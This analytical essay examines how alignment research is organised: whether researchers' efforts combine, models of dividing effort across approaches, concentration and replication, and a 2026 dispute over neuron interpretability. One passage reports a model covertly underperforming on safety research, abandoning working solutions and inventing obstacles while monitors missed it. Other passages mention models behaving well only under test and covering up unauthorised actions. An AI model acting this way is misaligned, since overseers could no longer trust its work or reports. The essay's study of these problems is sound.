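Nate Soares of MIRI argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a strong newcomer starts a new direction instead. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Christiano gained nothing from each other's programmes, and that the arrival of John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy did not speed up either of them. He thought assistants and good organisation might make one of these leaders twice as fast. He had tried several times to get people capable of leading research to work in the same direction, and had failed.

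He did not think anyone was doing anything wrong. There are many possible approaches, few people have a strong intuition about any of them, and two people who do are unlikely to favor the same one. He worried about how long a solution would take. In his toy model, every leader's approach would eventually work, but only after 30 years, so adding leaders would not bring the solution any closer.

Several readers disputed the model. One suggested giving each approach the same chance of success every year. If one approach takes 30 years on average, the first success among n approaches then comes after 30 ÷ n years on average, as if everyone had worked together. Another agreed that trying more approaches improves the best result, but pointed out that each might still need some minimum time. The last column below assumes a minimum of ten years.

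| Number of separate approaches | Each takes exactly 30 years | Success can come at any time | No success in the first ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 30 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 20 | 30 years | 1.5 years | 11 years |

The last column uses 10 + 20 ÷ n and seems the most realistic, since a research programme rarely succeeds in its first month. In that column, going from one approach to four saves 15 years, but going from four to 20 saves only four more.

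The same formula gives a rough idea of how much losing one leader would lengthen the expected wait. With four approaches, the wait rises from 15 years to 10 + 20 ÷ 3, or about 16.7. With 20, it rises by less than a month. If Soares is right that nobody else would take up a lost leader's approach, that leader is irreplaceable in one sense, but the field can still have enough other chances. This holds only if the approaches are about equally promising. If only one works, losing its leader could end the field's chance of success without anyone knowing it.

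Other readers questioned whether the subject itself keeps alignment researchers' efforts from combining. One blamed the culture of the forums, where writing up one's own ideas is more fun and earns more approval than building on someone else's. In academic research, reviewers would reject a paper that ignored existing work. Another pointed out that hardly any large project speeds up in proportion to the number of people on it, so alignment may not be unusual. Researchers can also help each other without sharing a programme, because a newcomer who reads about failed approaches can avoid repeating them.

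Soares's examples are mostly theorists. Empirical alignment researchers can build on each other's work more easily, because they can share code, models and data and check each other's results. RLHF passed from Christiano and Irving to Leike and then to product teams, and each group used what the one before had built. Within a year of the two papers on sparse autoencoders, researchers at several companies had improved the method. Theoretical work can also continue without its originator to some extent, as when ARC's researchers kept developing Christiano's agenda while he was in government. However, they had chosen to join an organisation built around that agenda, and someone who didn't share Christiano's intuitions would probably not have applied.

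### What AI agents can take over

AI agents don't have agendas of their own to defend, which might make them easier to combine in large numbers than people. In mathematics and cryptography, they already let one person do work that used to need a large team. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how dozens of agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one researcher and a model, after 60 hours of the model's work, found a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that experts had been examining for two years.

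Agents also contribute ideas and do more than quickly carry out a plan. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic guided the approach that led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

In all three cases, however, someone had already stated the problem, and there was a clear way to check the answer, such as running a proof through a checker or trying an attack. Much of alignment lacks both. Researchers disagree about what it would mean to solve the problem, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Olah and Christiano are influential largely because they stated problems that others then wanted to work on. Agents could more easily take over the parts of alignment that have a clear score, such as the search for fixes that Anthropic is trying to automate.

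Google DeepMind's experience suggests that people still do much of the steering. In October 2026 the company reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The 88% figure counts changes, not hours, so it could include changes where a person wrote one sentence of advice. It also covers the whole company, not alignment research specifically. The next month DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, so the human share of the work may be shrinking quickly.

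AI agents pose a further difficulty as replacements for alignment researchers, because they are the kind of system the researchers are trying to align. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as research on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

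The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring and similar work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. Building model organisms involves this sort of task, so that agenda may be harder than most to hand over to agents. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A lab that replaced its alignment researchers with agents might have nobody left who could tell when an experiment had failed because the agent had not really tried.

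This makes experienced researchers harder to replace as judges of work by other people and agents, even if agents do nearly all of the coding. It also creates a new dependence on the models themselves. If many alignment groups use the same two or three models, a reluctance in one of them could weaken dozens of projects at once, even otherwise unconnected ones.

### More influence for those who choose

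Suppose a project takes ten months, of which a researcher spends two choosing the problem and judging the results, while the experiments take the other eight. If agents make the experiments ten times faster, the project takes

2 + 8 ÷ 10 = 2.8 months

The project finishes about 3.6 times sooner, but choosing and judging now take up 71% of the time instead of 20%. Even if the experiments took no time, it would still need two months for choosing and judging. The researcher's judgement now limits how fast the project can go, so a lab that wants to go faster has more reason to compete for people who choose well than for people who run experiments well.

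Agents could also change how much of the field's work a few people direct. Suppose there are 600 researchers who each choose their own problems. Ten of them direct 1.7% of the work. If only those ten get 50 agents each, and each agent does as much as one researcher, the ten direct 510 out of 1,100 units of work, or 46%. If all 600 get 50 agents each, the ten direct 1.7% again. The effect depends on how managers and donors divide the computing power.

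Human assistants also limit a leader's influence in ways that agents may not. A MATS fellow can propose a different project, apply to another mentor or leave and start an organisation. Junior researchers eventually become senior ones with ideas of their own. If labs hire fewer of them because agents are cheaper, fewer people will learn to choose research problems. The field could then produce more research but have fewer people who could replace a leader who leaves.

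Agents could also have the opposite effect. Someone with an unpopular idea has usually needed a grant, a team or a job at a company to test it. With agents, that person could run the experiments alone, and an agenda with one main researcher, such as Byrnes's, could produce as much work as a small group. A researcher who lost a team, as MIRI's theorists did in 2024, would be set back less. This depends partly on whether companies sell access to the best agents. If they keep their strongest models for internal use, the people who gain most will be those who already decide what the companies study.

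## Whether concentration makes the field productive or fragile

A small group that directs most of a field's work may reach a solution sooner than a scattered field would, or may lead everyone into the same mistake. Philosophers of science have modeled this trade-off, and studies of medicine and other sciences give some idea of how it turns out in practice.

### What a close-knit field gains and risks

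People who already know each other can start work quickly. Alex Altair is an independent researcher who recently recruited for a new team called Dovetail. He told Transformer that he has to vet any stranger who applies, whereas someone he knows can just message him. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which in AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

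People in close contact also pass on knowledge that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser. Descriptions had been published, but he found nobody who had got one working from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in touch with someone who had already built one. Training neural networks also involves many small choices that papers leave out, so a researcher who can ask the person at the next desk has an advantage.

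Some projects also need a large team. RLHF on a big model takes people to run the training, write the code and manage those who judge the outputs. If every researcher worked in a different direction, no one would finish such a project.

The risks are that everyone makes the same mistake, that nobody tries some promising ideas, and that the field suddenly loses someone it relied on. These risks don't always occur together. If 200 people pursue one approach, the field can easily survive losing any one of them, but all 200 may be wrong. A shared mistake is less likely among ten theorists who each pursue their own approach, but a single resignation could end any of those approaches.

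### How to divide people between approaches

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher pointed out that what looks sensible for each scientist can be bad for the field. If everyone works on the approach most likely to be right, nobody works on the second most likely, even if it is nearly as good. In his model, an approach's chance of success rises with the number of people working on it, but each extra person adds less than the one before.

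Take ten researchers and two approaches, with invented numbers. There is a 60% chance that A is the right approach, a 30% chance that B is, and a 10% chance that neither is. If an approach is right, n people working on it will find the solution with probability n ÷ (n + 1). With seven people on A and three on B, the field's chance of success is

0.6 × 7/8 + 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.75

The last two columns show each person's chance of being the one who solves the problem.

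| People on A | People on B | Field's chance of success | Chance for each person on A | Chance for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 54.5% | 5.5% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 69.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 75.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 6 | 4 | 75.4% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 75.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Moving one person from A to B raises the field's chance of solving the problem from 54.5% to 69%. The best split is six people on A and four on B. Kitcher argued that ambition can bring a field close to this split. If whoever solves the problem gets all the credit, the first person to switch to B raises their own chance of getting it from 5.5% to 15%. Others follow until seven are on A and three are on B, when nobody can gain by switching.

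Many alignment researchers care more about whether someone solves the problem than about who gets the credit. If each of them asks which approach is most likely to work, they will all choose the same one. If they ask where one more person would help most, they will spread out even better than people who want credit. But they would need to know how many others are working on each approach, and the 2025 review could often give only ranges such as 10 to 50. Someone also has to fund the less popular approaches, which is harder to arrange when one funder supplies more than half the money.

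With more approaches, the case for spreading out becomes stronger. Suppose that ten people each try a different approach, that each approach has a 10% chance, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Suppose ten researchers each work on a different approach, and each approach has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. If all ten work on one approach instead, they do better only if working together raises its chance of success from 10% to more than 65%. Smaller groups need a smaller increase.

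| Number of approaches | People on each | Chance each approach needs to match ten separate ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 2 | 19% |
| 2 | 5 | 41% |
| 1 | 10 | 65% |

Pairs are easy to justify, since a joint attempt can beat two separate ones without doubling one person's chance of success. A team of ten makes sense mainly when the project is too big for one person. If each person working alone had a 1% chance, at least one of ten separate attempts would succeed about 10% of the time, and a joint attempt would only have to beat that. Much experimental work on large models is probably like this. Theory may not be, if Soares is right that leading alignment researchers rarely speed up each other's work.

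The 65% also depends on people recognising the approach that worked. If nobody could tell and a company picked one of the ten at random, its chance of picking one that worked would fall back to 10%. Telling which approach worked is a serious problem in alignment, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Variety is therefore worth much more if some researchers compare approaches instead of promoting their own.

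### How good communication can mislead a field

Researchers who share everything can also give up on a good idea too soon. Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, showed this in 2007 with simulated scientists who choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever method they think is better, and update their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If they all come to think the new method is worse, they stop trying it and never find out whether they were wrong.

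A simpler version shows why this happens. Say that the old method works half the time and the new one really works 60% of the time. Four groups each try the new method five times, and drop it if the results they have seen include fewer than 50% successes. A group that sees only its own five results has a 32% chance of dropping the method. The chance that all four do so is

0.317⁴ ≈ 0.01

If the four groups pool their 20 results, there is a 13% chance that fewer than ten are successes, in which case all four drop the better method. Pooling makes each group more likely to be right, but it also makes all four about 13 times as likely to be wrong together, leaving nobody to discover the mistake.

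In Zollman's simulations, communities where everyone saw everyone's results settled fastest but were more often wrong than those where each scientist heard from only two others. He later gave research on stomach ulcers as an example. In 1954 Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients and found none. Most researchers then lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for their work.

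Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found in 2017 that more communication among simulated scientists does harm only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, each has little data, and the new method is only slightly better. This may apply to alignment, which has few researchers and hard problems. However, the simulated scientists get clear feedback on every attempt, which alignment researchers often do not.

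Zollman also found that stubbornness can protect a field in the same way as poor communication, because stubborn people keep testing ideas that others have dropped. The leaders who frustrated Soares by refusing to work in the same direction may therefore have helped the field. But too much of both is harmful, because stubborn researchers who rarely hear from each other may never agree, even when the evidence is clear.

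### When different approaches fail together

Spreading people over ten approaches helps much less if all ten rely on the same assumption. In the next table, each approach still has a 10% overall chance of working, but none can work unless the shared assumption is true.

| Chance that the assumption is true | Each approach's chance if it is true | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% |
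| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, ten approaches are no better than one. A field with many agendas and leaders can look varied and still be in this position.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses of this kind. They considered "defence in depth", which combines several imperfect protections so that harm occurs only if all of them fail at once. Ten independent protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the chance stays at 10%.

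The table shows how many of seven alignment techniques each condition could cause to fail. Two of them are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and a version of it in which an AI system gives the feedback. Another two are debate between models and weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns of activity in a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among AI helpers and then trains a better model on what they achieve together.

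| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in their development | 4 | 0 |
| Training on a narrow bad habit causes broad misbehaviour | 4 | 0 |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
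| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers can't or won't accept the cost of safety | 2 | 1 |

The two kinds of feedback training and weak-to-strong generalisation are cheap, and companies can easily add them to their usual training. These three methods share almost all their weaknesses, so using them together protects much less than it might seem to. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend more work on whether developers can combine them.

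These are judgements based on argument, not measurements of how often techniques fail, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. It is also inconsistent. In their table, they rate iterated amplification as free of the risks from deception and collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both.

Their general point still affects how the field should choose what to work on, because a less reliable technique can be more useful if it fails at different times. Suppose a company's main protection fails 10% of the time. Adding a second one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 3% chance (0.1 × 0.3).

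The variety of approaches in a field doesn't depend only on the variety of people in it. Christiano co-wrote the 2017 paper on RLHF and the papers that introduced debate and iterated amplification, and according to Dung and Mai's table, the only weakness all three techniques share is dangerous generalisation. Researchers at rival companies who have never met may use approaches that share most of their weaknesses, because they train models in the same way.

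### Evidence from other sciences

The models can't measure how often close-knit groups get things wrong in practice. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans examined 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the expression of a human gene. Repeating all the experiments would have been too expensive, so they compared the claims with data from a programme in which robots had measured the effects of thousands of chemicals on cells. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' results showed a change in the same direction.

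They then took 2,493 claims that were supported by more than one paper and for which the robots had found an effect that held across conditions. They called a claim's community centralised if a few authors had written many of the papers on it while most had written only one. Going from the least to the most centralised community multiplied the odds of replication by 0.36. For example, if 75% of claims from the least centralised communities replicated (odds of 3 to 1), about 52% from the most centralised would (odds of 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 to 1).

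Widely supported claims that only a centralised community had studied were no more likely to replicate than claims from a single paper. Papers with authors in common agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Several papers by the same people confirming a result are therefore weaker evidence than the same number by separate teams.

The study can't prove that centralisation made the claims less reliable. Outside teams may prefer to follow up claims that already look solid, which would produce the same pattern. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied across the robots' experiments, but this probably only partly solves the problem. They also accept that people who keep working together are more productive. Concentration may therefore give a field more results but make each one less trustworthy.

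A field may not become less concentrated as it grows. Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*. As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to the most cited 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, while the share going to the least cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

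Leading papers were also harder to displace in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each field's 50 most cited papers from one year to the next. The correlation, which would be 1 if the order never changed, was 0.25 for fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for those with 100,000. The proportion of papers that tended to replace the work they cited, rather than build on it, was 49% in the smaller fields and 13% in the larger ones. They argue that readers who can't keep up judge new papers by how they relate to famous ones, so authors write with the famous papers in mind. Field size still mattered after they accounted for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes.

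Alignment is still small by this standard. The 2025 review had 772 listings for the year, including repeats. If output grew by 21% a year, like the number of staff, it would take about 13 years to reach 10,000. AI agents could get it there much sooner, and having more papers than anyone has time to read might strengthen the influence of a few well-known researchers.

### The argument over insularity

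Some alignment researchers think their own field is too insular. Eight of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* said so, with some wanting more contact with academia and others more respect for AI ethics or social science. Four said people in the field did not think for themselves enough, and one of them, Alex Turner, worried about "hero worship" of its leaders. The interviewer chose people partly for their varied opinions and could not interview anyone from MIRI, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

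Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a sharper version of this criticism in 2025 in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. In their view, both groups read human traits into what they saw, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory to test. They noted that most of the papers claiming to find scheming came from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expected powerful AI to arrive soon. They argued that people with that expectation may mistake a model's confusion for scheming.

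The best-known ape study also shows that researchers in such a field can correct its mistakes. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to show that a chimpanzee named Nim could form sentences in sign language. When he studied the videotapes, he saw that Nim was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts and copying their signs. Terrace published this finding in 1979, and funding for ape-language research declined. Many of Summerfield's team were also insiders in their field, AI safety, and worked at Britain's AI Security Institute.

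Since 2025, the evidence of misbehaviour has become harder to dismiss as a product of artificial tests. Lindsey lists incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorised actions. OpenAI's experiment with GPT-6 Astra used matched tasks, a control that many ape studies lacked. These findings address part of the criticism, but a model's motives remain open to interpretation, and much of the evidence comes from the companies that built the models.

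Company researchers may also face pressure to understate AI's dangers. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was much lower for publishing claims about how good AI will be than for discussing its downsides. A close-knit group inside a company could therefore exaggerate some dangers and play down others.

Speed is the usual defence of insularity, but it explains only some of the field's habits. Jacob Hilton of ARC explained that someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years may see writing papers as a waste of time. In 2023, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues. They tended to give three reasons: they were too busy and nobody wanted to, everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and they did not know how to write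 such papers.

Machine learning researchers are also in a hurry. They post their papers online before sending them to conferences, so readers do not have to wait for the reviewers. Alignment researchers could do the same with some extra writing. The need for speed is a good reason to publish a result before outsiders have checked it, but they can still check it afterwards, so it is a weak reason never to ask them.

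### Who challenged the standard view of neurons

A dispute in autumn 2026 shows how a mistake can spread through a close-knit field, and who is likely to notice it. For several years, most mechanistic interpretability researchers thought they could not understand a network one neuron at a time. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

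The leading explanation was superposition, the name researchers gave to the overlapping storage of features that sparse autoencoders are designed to untangle.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire helped establish this view when he worked with Olah at OpenAI. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that they had misread the evidence. In 2019 the two had found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, and concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that it was the only circuit of its kind he saw. When he added ordinary design improvements that came after InceptionV1, without changing its size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

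Counting positive and negative activity separately, Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He warns that the numbers are preliminary and depend on the threshold for "one thing".

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, soon found something similar using a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), they looked at both what makes a neuron active and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it was adding the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less.

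Researchers outside the original group had already found evidence against the standard view. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that describing a language model's computation took no more neurons than features from a sparse autoencoder. Two of the co-authors, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, had founded Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems. Cammarata's essay attracted much more attention, and he knew that there had never been a second example, which outsiders could not easily have learned from published papers.

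This differs from medicine, where outsiders published more in a star's field after the star died. Olah is alive, and his own company published some of the work that questions his conclusions. Its first author, Jasmine Shone, came through a fellowship programme, so newcomers in alignment can challenge a leading view from inside the organisation that developed it. But the original example had been public since 2020, and a field with more rival groups might have looked for a second circuit sooner, before researchers spent so much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders.

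The new view also has critics and qualifications. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) accepts that superposition probably doesn't occur in the neurons within a layer, but thinks something like it does occur in the stream of information between layers. If that is right, the sparse autoencoders Cunningham's team applied to this stream in 2023 still had overlapping features to separate, while those Anthropic applied to neurons may not have.

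A team of newcomers tested Goodfire's claim, based on a single model, that a model needs only a few of its neurons at any moment. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that accompanied Cammarata's essay, reported that keeping about 7.8% of the relevant neurons made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse. The newcomers' *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 openly available models, allowing the same loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, too many for a person to read for every word, however clear each one is.

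This was the team's first post on LessWrong, and it initially drew no comments, whereas Cammarata's essay went viral. Outsiders can check a famous researcher's claims, but other researchers may not notice when they do.

### What might make the field less fragile

More funders would mainly help with ideas that nobody tries, as long as they judge proposals independently. Suppose that an unusual proposal has a 30% chance of getting money from any one funder. With three funders who decide separately, its chance of getting money from at least one is

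1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

If all three follow the same adviser, it stays at 30%. Many donors already take Coefficient's advice, so new donors who do the same would add money but little variety. A new funder would help the field more by hiring its own technical advisers, preferably including some who disagree with Coefficient's, and reserving part of its budget for approaches that few people are working on.

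Outside entrants are the best protection against shared mistakes, but only if they are free to disagree. A training programme that teaches newcomers their mentors' agenda enlarges the field without making it much more independent. Donors could instead pay researchers to repeat the most influential experiments by groups they have never worked with, and to publish the results whatever they show. Evidence from drug research suggests such a check is more useful than another confirmation by the original group. Vetting strangers takes time, as Altair said, but a funder could do it once for several organisations.

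Publishing methods helps most when a researcher leaves, because others can then continue the work, which was not possible with MIRI's secret research. It also makes mistakes easier to find. The newcomers could test Goodfire's claim because the company had published its procedure and used a model that anyone can download. The experience of Collins's laser builders suggests that a written description is not always enough, so researchers should also share their code and spend time with anyone who tries to repeat the work.

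A second supervisor would protect newcomers if they suddenly lost their mentor. In *Superstar Extinction*, collaborators who had worked with no other elite scientist lost nearly twice as much output as the average collaborator. MATS and similar programmes could cheaply give every fellow a second mentor at a different organisation, preferably one working on a different agenda, because mentors with the same views may make the same mistakes. Fellows might get conflicting advice, but that would teach them that the field's leaders disagree.

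Shared access to models would let outsiders check results that only company employees can check now, such as Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that anyone can download are enough for many questions, and even Shone and Dunlap took their "John" example from one of Meta's downloadable models. But some behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, which companies have good reason to protect from theft. A company could let approved outsiders run experiments on its computers without giving them a copy of the model. To make the results independent, it would also have to let them choose their questions and publish without its approval, apart from a short check for security risks. Of the five remedies, this one depends most on the companies' cooperation, and they have the most to lose from what outsiders might find.
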